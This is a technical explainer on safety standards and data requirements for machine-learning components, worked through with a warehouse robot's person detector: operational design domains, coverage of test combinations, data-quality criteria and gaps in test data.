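The report assigns its own robot level A1 and Class II, but gives little evidence for the class. Its table marks twelve combinations of property and stage that need analysis, and the report includes the analysis for only one of them, verifiability in the third stage. The criteria for that combination are kinds of evidence, such as image-level metrics, test plans and independently reviewed results, and they set no numerical threshold for the network to meet. For the other eleven combinations, the report states only that the same analysis applies.

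The example therefore shows the procedure, but a developer can't reuse its result. The person detector may also be the harder case. A laser can check an estimated distance, but people have to decide whether a pair of legs under a raised pallet counts as a person. If the developers can't find adequate methods for even one necessary property, their detector is in Class III, even though it has the same architecture as the example and does a similar job. The report gives them further methods to try, including four criteria for the data, a process FMEA of the training and a statistical evaluation of the finished model.

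### Which software techniques carry over

Annex A of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition goes through the tables of part 3 and comments on each technique. A note limits the annex to Class I elements, but many of its comments also concern trained models. The annex calls libraries and similar code "use case independent" and the models "use case dependent". For most techniques, it simply states that they apply to AI elements too. The exceptions mostly concern the inside of the model:

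| Technique | Libraries and runtime code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management, regression validation, black-box testing | Applicable | Applicable |
| Traceability from safety requirements | Applicable | Difficult in some cases |
| Coding standards | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Structural coverage | Applicable | Applicable to the code describing the model, but less expressive |
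| Formal verification | Possible for portions | Hardly possible for the whole system |

Configuration management, which means recording every version and what went into it, works for parameter files as it does for code, provided the record includes the data and settings used in training. Regression validation, which means repeating tests after a change, also carries over, but repairs may take much more work. In an ordinary program, an engineer who corrects the braking distance can often show which modules use the figure and retest only those. Retraining a model can change every parameter, so Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system each time. The annex instead makes full revalidation depend on the impact of the change, so a developer who wanted to avoid it would need some way to show that the impact was small.

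Traceability is difficult when the requirement is hard to spell out. The annex gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians, which leaves open whether the developers have considered a person in a wheelchair. It also cites standards for safety sensors that define person detection in traceable terms, such as a certain number of pixels or measurements returning a value within a tolerance. Developers of the warehouse detector could use such definitions, and could also trace "detect crouching people" to particular training and test images. But they cannot trace it further to particular parameters, because training adjusts the parameters for all the images together. A reviewer can therefore use the trace to confirm that the data included crouching people, but not that the model learned to recognise them.

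Coding standards limit constructs that often lead to mistakes, such as recursion or pointers. These limits can't be applied to a file of parameters, which contains no such constructs. For a related measure, the limit on the number of lines in a module, the annex suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead. An assessor can check this limit, but meeting it does not make a network readable.

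Structural coverage is far less useful for testing a neural network than for testing conventional code. If testers run the laser-scanner program only with readings above two metres, the line that applies the brakes never runs, and a coverage tool reports that line as untested. The annex notes that a neural network typically has no branching statements. It also repeats much the same arithmetic for every image, so a single picture of an empty aisle can run every line and give 100% statement coverage before the developers have tested the detector on a person.

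According to the annex, formal verification is difficult because of the size of the executable code. For the person detector, a more basic obstacle is that nobody can define "person" in terms of pixel values, and a mathematical proof that the detector finds every person would require such a definition. Developers can still prove narrower statements, for example that the score always stays in the range from 0 to 1, but these do not show that the detector will find the kneeling worker.

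Morikawa and Matsubara disagree with the annex about equivalence classes and boundary values. In this method, testers divide the inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then test a few from each group and some on either side of the boundaries. The annex lists the method as applicable to AI elements, while Morikawa and Matsubara maintain that it cannot work for statistical machine learning. They are closer to the truth for learned parameters, because the method relies on one member of a group to represent the others. In the laser-scanner program, one reading below two metres can represent the rest because the same line of code handles them all. The detector finds some crouching people and misses others, so finding one is weak evidence that it will find the next. The groups are still useful for planning a test, but each needs many images.

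The annex also notes that developers commonly train models with uncertified commercial software such as TensorFlow, then convert them with TensorRT, which it describes as certified. Conversion can reduce a model's accuracy even if the converter is certified. The annex calls stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, "not appropriate" for AI elements, but gives no reason. The person detector, however, scores each image separately and doesn't need to remember earlier ones.

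### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the technical report describes only one way to build an AI system. The text he quotes divides the system into a model, which represents knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model for tasks such as prediction. He compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. The person detector roughly fits this description, since the braking program sends it an image and receives a score.

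His counterexample is adaptive control, in which a neural network changes the commands that steer a vehicle. After an airliner lost its normal flight controls in 1989, NASA developed a way to fly an MD-11 using engine thrust alone. The pilots used the controls as usual, and a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands. Engineers had trained the network beforehand, but it continued to adapt in flight.

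According to Ladkin, this controller does not fit the division. It issues commands instead of predictions, does not query a separate model, and affects its next inputs by moving the aircraft. The text he quotes also compares the algorithm to a software library and states that it does not play "a functional safety role". But a controller that issues wrong commands can cause harm. Ladkin adds that the report does not define "model" or "algorithm", and concludes that the report will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

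The published report addresses some of these objections. Ladkin's quotations differ from the published clause and appear to come from a draft. The published clause distinguishes a model from its parameters and states that functional safety depends on both. It no longer states that the algorithm has no role in safety. The report now defines "AI model" but still doesn't define "algorithm". A trained controller fits the new description if its network structure is the model and its weights are the parameters. A note to the three-stage diagram also states that the diagram omits feedback loops.

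Ladkin's conclusion still holds for networks that learn during operation. The report's table does not provide for their use in a safety function, and a later clause adds only that they can deviate from their specification, are difficult to validate and need very careful consideration. The missing feedback loops also matter in the warehouse, even though its detector is frozen. If people drove the robot while collecting the training images, they may have slowed down early for anyone ahead. A robot that brakes later gets closer to people, so its behaviour changes the mix of images the detector receives.

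Ladkin proposes a simpler test for systems that do have a model answering queries. The hazard analysis should establish which queries will arise and whether developers can argue that the model is accurate on them. This describes the detector's problem well, but it does not explain how to make the argument when the queries are images that nobody can list in advance.

### Binding rules and drafts

The technical report is informative, which means it contains guidance but no requirements. The annexes that classify the robot and interpret the techniques are also informative. Strictly speaking, nobody can comply with the report or violate it, so a certificate of conformity to it would be meaningless. But Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations may treat such a document as evidence of how the profession views its own practice. After an accident, a manufacturer might have to explain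 why it ignored the report.

Requirements are to follow in part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification whose parts 2 and 3 contain guidance and examples. A joint working group of the AI and functional-safety committees is writing the series, according to the British standards body BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2. The German standards body DIN summarises part 1 as covering properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Part 1 applies to AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop or verify safety functions. Developers are to use it together with the functional-safety standard that already applies to their product. These summaries give no technique tables or acceptance thresholds, so it isn't yet publicly clear what evidence the person detector would need.

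ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Comments at that stage can still lead to substantial changes.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC registered the final text of part 3 on 1 June 2026, ahead of the vote that closes in November. The new edition adopts the report's three classes as "software technology classes". The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. It does not mention Class III software at this point. The corresponding sentence for part 3 in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* is garbled and lists all three classes without separate conditions.

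If the final wording matches the draft of part 1 of TS 22440, a developer whose person detector is in Class II will have a recognised route through IEC 61508 for the first time. The 2010 edition has no such classes. The developer would need both the new edition and part 1 to follow this route, so if the new edition appears first, the route would depend on requirements still in draft.

A note in the same draft allows SILs for hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. A supplier could therefore offer a computer suitable for a SIL 2 function and advertise it for running person detectors. That claim could be accurate, but it would apply only to the computer. The draft of part 3 also has a new annex called "Data Driven Systems". Judging by the headings that IEC has released, it covers systems that people configure by entering data, such as the robot's maximum load, rather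 than trained models.

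## Specifying the operational design domain

A statement such as "the detector misses fewer than 1% of crouching people" is true only under certain assumptions, like the clean lens and working lamps in Burton's requirement. Developers record these assumptions in the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions a system or model is designed for. The ODD guides which pictures they collect, which cases they test and where the operator may use the robot, so a gap in it tends to reappear in all three.

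The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, quotes the definition in SAE J3016, the industry's classification of driving automation. The definition covers limits on weather, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), distinguishes the ODD, a specification that developers can change, from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the system will run. In this case, those conditions are the actual warehouse, including its night cleaners, visitors and puddles. Where the warehouse has conditions outside the ODD, the standard calls for measures against the resulting risk.

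### Four kinds of input

The person detector's software accepts any image of the right size. For colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour, the number of possible images has about 2.2 million digits. Nearly all of them look like static and will never occur in a warehouse. The IET guidance calls the set of all possible images the input domain space and describes three other spaces.

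The operational domain space contains the inputs that the model may receive in its intended use, including those with environmental effects such as glare from a wet floor. The failure domain space contains inputs it may receive if another part of the system fails, such as an image that is half black because of a loose cable. The adversarial domain space contains inputs it may receive during an attack, such as an image of somebody wearing a printed patch that hides them from the detector.

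These spaces can overlap. If the camera software hangs and keeps sending an old picture of an empty aisle, the cause is a failure, but the picture is identical to one from normal operation. The developers therefore need another way to detect the fault, such as a counter that has to increase with every new image.

An ODD mainly describes the operational space in terms that people can check without running the model. The description is much coarser than the space. For example, "one person standing in an aisle lit at 300 lux" fits a huge number of different images, some of which may look very unlike the training images.

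### Attributes, limits and exclusions

To write an ODD, developers choose attributes and state which values of each they allow. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) expresses operating conditions mathematically. If A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of possible values of n attributes, a single condition is a list with one value from each set. An ODD is then a set of such lists:

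ODD ⊆ A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

The operational design domain is often smaller than the set of all combinations of allowed values, because some limits depend on others. For example, a robot may be allowed to travel at 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor but only at 0.8 metres per second on a wet one, where it takes longer to stop.

Developers of automated vehicles can take the attributes for their ODD from a published taxonomy, such as the one in ISO 34503 or BSI's PAS 1883, published in 2020. The ISO 34503 taxonomy has three main branches: scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rainfall and illumination) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO 34503 also sets rules for the written definition, which can contain inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. Its boundaries must be objective, such as "at least 100 lux at floor level" rather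 than "well lit". *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* argues that both documents misname their contents, because they list the attributes of operating conditions in general, and such a list becomes an ODD only when a developer adds the limits of a particular system.

The three branches of ISO 34503 suit the warehouse well enough, but most of the detail does not. The standard has clauses on roundabouts and snowfall but no headings for posture or clothing, so the robot's developers have to add those headings themselves.

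Developers also have to decide whether conditions that the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't mention fall inside or outside it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the concept to farm machinery, describes two modes from the OpenODD format. Restrictive mode places unspecified conditions outside the ODD, and permissive mode places them inside. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) supports only restrictive definitions for now. Restrictive mode is more cautious for a safety function because developers make no claims about conditions they have not considered.

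A small restrictive ODD for the person detector might look like this:

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD, and the measure that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Indoor aisles | Loading dock and yard: the route planner has no routes there |
| Robot speed | Up to 1.5 m/s, or 0.8 m/s on wet floors | Faster: the drive controller limits the speed |
| Lighting | Daylight, full lamps, dimmed lamps, daylight mixed with lamps, light from behind the person; at least 100 lux | Below 100 lux: a light sensor stops the robot |
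| Floor | Bare concrete, light paint, dark paint, wet concrete | Other surfaces: the operator asks the developers before changing a floor |
| Posture | Standing, walking, bending, crouching, sitting, lying | No exclusions |
| Clothing | Yellow vest, dark work clothes, light work clothes, padded coat, rain gear | Other clothing: visitors put on a vest |
| Occlusion | None of the body hidden, up to 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% | More than 75%: the robot slows down at blind corners |
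| Lens | Clean and undamaged | Dirty or cracked: a technician checks it before every shift |

The right-hand column is as important as the middle one. An exclusion protects people only if something other than the detector enforces it. For example, a visitor who walks in without a vest is outside the ODD, but the robot still drives towards them.

### From the whole system to the model

The table describes the conditions for the learned part. The robot as a whole has its own ODD, and developers have to derive one from the other. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, sets out how to do this for aircraft, as groundwork for an aviation standard on AI.

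Engineers start from the operational domain of the end product, which covers all the foreseeable conditions in which it has to fulfil its missions. As they divide the product into subsystems, they allocate part of this domain to each one as its operational design domain (ODD). The allocation continues down to the machine-learning constituent, a unit that contains one or more models and the ordinary code that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Each model then gets its own ODD, which is often smaller than the constituent's but may be the same. Engineers can also make a model's ODD larger than the system's operational domain to gain some robustness.

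At each level, three groups of parameters describe the ODD. Environmental parameters, such as temperature and brightness, are external to the product, while operational parameters, such as speed and altitude, are internal to it. System health parameters specify whether the product must work only when everything is intact or also with a worn or failed part. These parameters let developers deliberately include some of the IET's failure space, for example by requiring the detector to work with a few dead pixels.

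Their example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. Speed is given as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. The engineers assign a machine-learning constituent to the take-off phase, with Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The constituent must still handle airports below sea level, which it can do by switching to another function there. Engineers may also discover in service that heavy cargo aircraft exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft or they missed a requirement, in which case the limit should have been higher, perhaps Mach 0.5.

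Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that a model can encounter by its position relative to the ODD:

| Category | Position relative to the model's ODD | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior, and correct | An ordinary take-off |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Limits that do not occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
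| Outlier | Outside | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a processing error | 20,000 feet, scaled wrongly to 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside, but only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

An input's category depends on the level. For example, the outlier in the table is a feasible corner case for the constituent, whose ODD extends below sea level. For each category, the engineers work out the possible effects, the resulting requirements and the countermeasures. Such an outlier leads to two requirements, that the constituent must receive and handle it and that it must not reach the model.

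Novelty causes the most trouble. In the example, the engineers described the envelope by altitude and speed and left out air temperature. Warm air lowers the Mach number, so the model receives a value that looks normal and gives an answer that suits different conditions. (The paper's figures are only schematic, since a drop from Mach 0.3 to 0.225 at constant airspeed would require air at about 190 °C.) Kaakai and colleagues observe that monitoring during operation may not detect novelty, because engineers who could measure the missing feature would already have made it a parameter.

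The warehouse's lamps can fail at any time, so the robot's constituent has to respond safely at every brightness. The developers have hardly any training images taken below 100 lux, so they limit the model to 100 lux and above. When the light sensor reads less than that, ordinary code stops the robot. This check serves the same purpose as the switch to another function below sea level.

A limit on the whole robot's operating conditions does not always translate directly into a limit on the images its model receives. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes this mismatch as a key difficulty. Suppose the robot's ODD excludes fog, which hardly matters indoors. When the robot leaves a cold store, moisture condenses on the lens and the detector receives foggy images even though the air is clear. The model's ODD therefore needs a limit on contrast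 or blur, although the robot's ODD only needs a limit on the weather.

### Counting the combinations

The warehouse ODD has five lighting conditions, four floor types, six postures, five kinds of clothing and four degrees of occlusion. Together they make 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 2,400 combinations, without counting differences in speed, distance or the state of the lens. One miss-free picture per combination would prove little. Supporting a claimed miss rate below 1% for each combination would take 300 miss-free pictures, as calculated earlier, or 720,000 in total.

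Rabe uses logical constraints to remove combinations that cannot occur, such as a car crossing a two-lane road on a motorway. If the only dark-painted floor is in a hall without windows, daylight never falls on it, alone or mixed with lamplight, which rules out 240 of the 2,400 combinations. These become possible again if somebody paints a floor dark in a hall with windows, so each constraint is an assumption that the operator has to keep true.

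Pairwise coverage reduces the work much further. Testers choose cases so that every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other attribute. Six postures and five kinds of clothing form 30 pairs, and each case contains only one of these pairs, so testers need at least 30 cases. With the numbers of values used here, 30 cases are also enough, which makes 9,000 pictures at 300 per case.

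Pairwise coverage can miss errors that depend on three or more values together. The detector in the earlier example was worst at detecting crouching people in dark clothes on a dark floor. In a set of 30 cases, crouching and dark clothes occur together exactly once, so the tests miss this weakness unless that case uses the dark floor rather than one of the other three. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 150 cases and could still miss an error that depends on four.

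The method also treats all cases as equally important, although some are common in the warehouse and others are very rare. It can vary only the attributes on the list. If the detector fails on people carrying ladders and "carried object" is not a listed attribute, even a test of all 2,400 combinations could miss the problem.

### What the hazard analysis adds and the limits remove

One way to find missing attributes is to start from the harm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how developers take the safety requirements for the whole system, analyse how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and give the component its own requirements. For the robot, the component's requirement would be to find a person early enough to brake. The IET guidance lists guidewords that hazard analysts use to think of deviations from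 such a function, and each of them can point to an attribute:

- "Part of" suggests a person who is only partly visible, such as a pair of legs under a raised pallet. The ODD covers this with occlusion.
- "Too late" suggests somebody who steps out from between two shelves. The ODD then needs the distance at which a person first comes into view.
- "As well as" suggests a person together with something else, such as a ladder or a trolley. The ODD needs the carried object as an attribute. With four values, it would raise the number of combinations from 2,400 to 9,600.

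The HARA also shows where an attribute needs finer values. A kneeling worker's head may be level with the robot's front edge, so a collision could injure them far more severely than it would somebody standing. That is a reason to divide "crouching" into several postures and test each one, even though few people crouch. The IET recommends that the analysis include a data scientist, who may know of failure modes the others have not come across.

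Developers can also narrow the ODD. If the detector does badly below 100 lux and a reliable light sensor stops the robot whenever the light drops below that level, errors that occur only in dim light can no longer cause a collision. But if the operator dims the lamps below 100 lux for six hours a night, the robot cannot work for a quarter of the day.

Narrowing the domain works less well for other attributes. At the site with floor-level shelves, a fifth of the people in the robot's path were crouching, and the detector missed 4.1% of everyone. Suppose all these shelves are in three of the ten aisles, and the operator keeps the robot out of those three. The share of crouching people might fall to 2% and the miss rate to 0.5%. However, the robot would serve only seven aisles, and it would still miss one in five of the workers who kneel there to pick up a dropped parcel. The restriction makes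 crouching rarer but doesn't change how the detector handles it. The developers could not exclude crouching itself from the domain, because nothing can enforce such a limit while people share the aisles with the robot.

Narrowing the ODD only on paper may be worse than leaving it wide. The measured miss rate improves because the testers leave out the difficult pictures, but the people in the warehouse are in as much danger as before.

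### The semantic gap

All this assumes that developers can name the attributes that matter. Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people expect of a system and what anyone manages to specify. The IET guidance illustrates it with the rule "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which makes no exception for a broken signal or a police officer waving the driver through.

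A neural network may also depend on features that the ODD omits. Developers describe the warehouse in terms that make sense to people, while training adjusts the parameters to any pattern of pixels that reduces the loss. The network may respond to the texture of a floor coating or the flicker of a certain type of lamp, which nobody would think of adding to the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives a reason to expect such omissions: in most cases, developers use a learned model because they cannot specify the domain well. ISO 34503 states that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, and it calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD. However, a robot can detect that it has left its ODD only through an attribute that somebody has listed, so a fallback helps when the light sensor reads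 80 lux but not when a lamp flickers.

One response is to refine the ODD repeatedly. According to Kaakai and colleagues, engineers find missing parameters during testing, while validating the ODD or from experience in service, and then add parameters or change ranges. ISO (2023) supports this by calling for tests inside, outside and at the boundary of the ODD. Each round improves the description, but developers usually learn about an attribute only after the model has failed because of it, and they also have to recognise what the failures have in common.

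Field data can shorten the search. If a safety bumper or a driver stops the robot when the detector has reported nobody, the robot can save the images so that people can look for a common feature. The collection is biased towards failures that something else detected, so a near miss in which the worker jumped aside may not be recorded.

The third reply is to describe the domain statistically. Kaakai and colleagues record permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often values occur. Developers can also test on a random sample of real encounters, which includes unlisted attributes in roughly their true proportions. If a certain reflective jacket appears in one encounter in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, even if nobody listed jackets as an attribute. But if a feature appears only once in 100,000 encounters, a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of containing no examples.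 The sample also represents only the sites and seasons it came from.

These replies do not fully resolve the problem, but they do change what a developer can sensibly claim. An ODD can support the claim that the developers identified certain attributes, tested them and enforced the stated limits, but not that the detector works in every condition the ODD describes. The remaining assurance has to come from random samples and from safety measures that do not depend on the detector.

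### Computing an ODD from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, take the statistical approach further and derive the whole ODD from recorded conditions. They work at the German Aerospace Center. Each recorded condition is a point x whose coordinates are measured quantities, and the method places a bell-shaped function around each retained point xᵢ:

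αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ) / wᵢₖ)²)

The width wᵢₖ determines how far the point's influence extends along coordinate k. The program calculates the widths from the distances between neighbouring points and makes them narrower for isolated ones. It then combines the functions into a single affinity:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

A new condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. One recorded point at a distance of one width gives an affinity of 0.61, and two such points give 0.85, so the affinity is highest where records are dense. The developers use held-out records to set the threshold, for instance so that it wrongly excludes at most 10% of similar future conditions. They can also supply conditions known to be outside the ODD, and the program then shrinks the nearest functions until the affinity at each of those conditions is low enough.

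Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains and on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, with 622,110 and 385,925 data points respectively. They already knew the ODDs, so they could check the result on a million new conditions for each part. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79% (vertical) and 74% (horizontal) of all the conditions tested. At the 10% threshold, however, the method found only 59% and 46% of the conditions that belonged inside, because the records did not cover large parts of the known ODDs.

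The method did far better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. In a region that the researchers had excluded from the vertical ODD, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points, while the new method accepted 4%. Adding examples from that region as counterexamples reduced the new method's error to 0.55%. The gain came from shapes with gaps or dents. On a ring-shaped domain, the hull matched the true area about as well as the new method.

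In the warehouse, the method would rarely accept a condition unlike anything on record, but it could also reject many in which the robot should work. In tests on a sparse domain with only five dimensions, it was sensitive to its settings. At a fixed threshold, the overlap between the computed and the true domain was at most 3% with the default widths and up to 59% with another setting. The method also needs measured quantities as inputs. The semantic gap remains because somebody still has to decide to record posture or lamp flicker before the program can use it.

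The main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the computed ODD shows where data are dense rather than where the system is safe. If workers often walk under raised pallets and the robot records it, the computed ODD will include that condition. They did not test the method under distribution shift or with mislabelled conditions, and they present it as a supplement to expert judgement. The IET guidance rightly warns developers against deriving users' needs from whatever data are available. The computed ODD is more useful as a check on the handwritten one. If the handwritten ODD includes wet floors at 100 lux and the computed one does not, the developers have probably claimed a condition for which they have too few pictures.

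## Collecting, labelling and splitting the data

Before developers collect more pictures of a condition in the ODD that they have too few of, they have to decide what to photograph and how much of it they need. They record these decisions as data requirements, for example "the test set shall contain at least 300 separate encounters with a crouching person". For a trained model, data requirements serve much of the purpose that a detailed specification serves for ordinary software. The IET guidance recommends basing data collection on these requirements.

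### From hazards to data requirements

The technical report in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition derives data requirements from the HARA and divides them into four criteria, labelled a to d. The right-hand column applies them to the warehouse:

| Criterion | What the developers check | Example for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| a | The data sets contain every safety-relevant scenario from the HARA | Pictures of people kneeling, stepping out from between shelves, or standing behind a raised pallet |
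| b | The test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk | Kneeling people in every kind of clothing, on every floor and in every light that the ODD allows |
| c | The test data for each situation are large and diverse enough | At least 300 separate encounters, with many different people at several sites |
| d | The results are stable for inputs that a person would put in the same group | The score stays above 0.2 when the kneeling worker moves an arm or a lamp flickers |

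To check criterion a, the developers translate each hazard into searchable attributes. For example, "The robot hits a kneeling worker" becomes "posture: crouching; position: in the robot's path; distance: about the braking distance". If the search returns no pictures, the dataset lacks that scenario.

Checking criterion b means looking at how the other attributes vary within the selected pictures. Of 500 pictures of crouching people, 460 might show a yellow vest. The set could still satisfy pairwise coverage, because the other 40 may include every other kind of clothing. But a miss rate calculated from all 500 would mostly describe people in vests. The technical report suggests restoring the balance by collecting more data, generating some by simulation, or removing some of the real data. Removing 400 of the vest pictures would leave only 100 pictures in total, too few to support a claim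 about crouching people.

Criterion c is harder to check, because developers can't count variety in attributes they haven't listed. The report therefore directs them to examine how they obtained the data. If two robots took every picture during the day shift, the set probably lacks variety in attributes that nobody listed. Criterion d concerns the trained model as well as the data. To check it, developers can make small changes to each picture and see whether the score crosses the threshold.

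Annex C of the report grades these measures as low, middle and high, mostly following a guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. At the low grade, developers need some data for each major risk factor. The middle grade adds pairwise coverage for the most relevant risks and a check of the data against the expected frequency of each attribute value. At the high grade, engineers set the coverage for each risk separately and may require every combination of three values. The annex doesn't link the grades to SILs, so the developers of a SIL 2 function have to justify the grade they choose. The annex also lets developers loosen the coverage standard when they can't get enough training data for a case, provided they record this and test the case separately in the complete system. This option needs care because models often perform worst on the cases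 with the least training data.

### What makes a data set sound

The IET names four factors to consider when trying to avoid systematic errors due to data:

- Independence means that the test data are separate enough from the training data to reveal overfitting.
- Reliability means that the input has an integrity that matches the risk. A faulty camera can defeat a well-trained detector, so the camera needs ordinary functional-safety engineering.
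- Bias arises when the data are not diverse or representative enough, or do not cover the whole problem.
- Drift is something the operator has to watch for after release.

The IET also cautions that more data is not always better, because a model can over-train on expected scenarios and then handle unusual ones badly.

AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, focuses on the content of the data sets. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. Relevant data match the place and equipment where the model will work, so pictures from a ceiling camera are not relevant to a robot with a camera at knee height. Complete data cover the operational design domain (ODD). Accurate data have correct labels and measurements,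 and balanced data contain enough of each kind of example.

The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* distinguishes balance, which is about how the parts of a data set compare with each other, from completeness, which is about how the data set compares with the intended operating domain. A set with 50,000 pictures of people and 50,000 of empty aisles is balanced by class, but it is incomplete if none of the people are crouching. Data can also be unbalanced in features other than class. In a medical example from AMLAS, DeepMind trained a model for acute kidney failure on records of which 93.6% came from men, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

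Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the four properties for a detector of British road signs:

| Property | Requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images representative of the vehicle's camera | A different camera, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | Only signs found on British roads | Images from Germany, after removal of irrelevant signs |
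| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole stop sign, even if something obscures it | Trained labellers and random checks |
| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class; some speed-limit signs removed |
| Completeness | Every viable combination of the listed conditions | Synthetic images added for heavy rain |

The example is useful because it records the compromises as well as the requirements. The compromise on balance, merging the wildlife signs, evens out the class sizes but adds no pictures of rare signs. A car may not need to know whether to expect deer or toads, so little is lost. In the warehouse, however, merging "crouching" with "standing" would hide the shortage of crouching people without improving the detector.

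The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in general. The AI Standards Hub lists fifteen characteristics from part 2, including accuracy, completeness, consistency, currentness and traceability. Part 3, which BSI published in 2024 and renumbered as a European standard in June 2025, contains requirements for managing data quality. The series can give a team a common vocabulary and an orderly process, but the team still needs the HARA to identify the specific cases that matter, such as crouching people.

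### Searching for gaps in the test data

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes a four-step process for improving a test set. Developers first choose a measure of data quality and identify the type of defect it can reveal. They then measure the existing test set and add data if the result is below their target. Next, they run the model on the new data. If it performs worse, the additions have exposed a weakness. Finally, they can repeat the process with another measure.

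In one case study, Sahu and Carlan tested a model that recognised stop signs in a German set of road-sign photographs with 43 classes. It originally missed 3.33% of the stop signs. None of the photographs showed snow, so they added artificial snow, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. They also altered images with an adversarial method, which made the model falsely report a stop sign in 25.82% of cases. In another test, they recorded which combinations of artificial neurons the test images activated. They then made synthetic images to activate the missing combinations, and the model missed 98.33% of the stop signs in them.

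In the other case study, the model marked the pixels that belonged to railway track. It was trained on 4,200 images, and Sahu and Carlan tested it on 1,000 more. It scored 57.68% on mean intersection over union, which compares the marked area with the correct area and is 100% for a perfect match. The test set covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels did not include fog. With artificial fog the score fell to 43.87%, and with random noise added to the pixels it fell below 5%.

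The fog result is the most useful for the warehouse because it gives a measured example of what pairwise coverage misses when a condition is left off the list. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single picture is enough to cover a combination.

The results with noise and unusual neuron activations are harder to interpret. Almost any model fails if an image is damaged badly enough, so a low score does not prove that the new images are good tests. Developers also have to establish that such images could occur in operation. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge this for adversarial images, and say they used artificial changes because they lacked the resources to collect new pictures. They did not retrain either model on the weaknesses they found, so their case studies support the search for gaps but do not show that the process makes a model safer.

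### Obtaining rare cases

The most direct way to fill a gap in the data is to stage the missing scene. The developers can disable the robot's drive and ask volunteers to kneel, sit or lie in its path while the camera records them. They should use many volunteers in ordinary work clothes, because if the same five people appear in every crouching picture, the detector may learn features of those people or of the aisle where they posed.

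Some scenes are too dangerous to stage, such as a worker falling in front of a robot moving at full speed. Simulation lets developers produce them safely and in large numbers. The simulator also records exactly where each simulated person is, so nobody has to label the images by hand. However, as the IET notes, synthetic data can only be as representative as the model that generates them. If a simulator draws every overall as a smooth blue surface, for example, the detector could learn to find smooth blue surfaces instead of people.

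The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists four things to assess before relying on a simulator: whether it suits the purpose, whether it can reveal faults, whether its programs are correct, and whether its results match reality. To check the last, the developers could photograph 200 real scenes and rebuild them in the simulator. If the detector misses 5% of the people in the photographs but only 1% in the simulated versions, the simulator makes detection too easy. AMLAS guidance also requires developers to record the simulator's settings so that others can repeat the collection, and to show that the simulator's differences from reality do not matter for safety.

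### Sampling by risk and correcting the estimate

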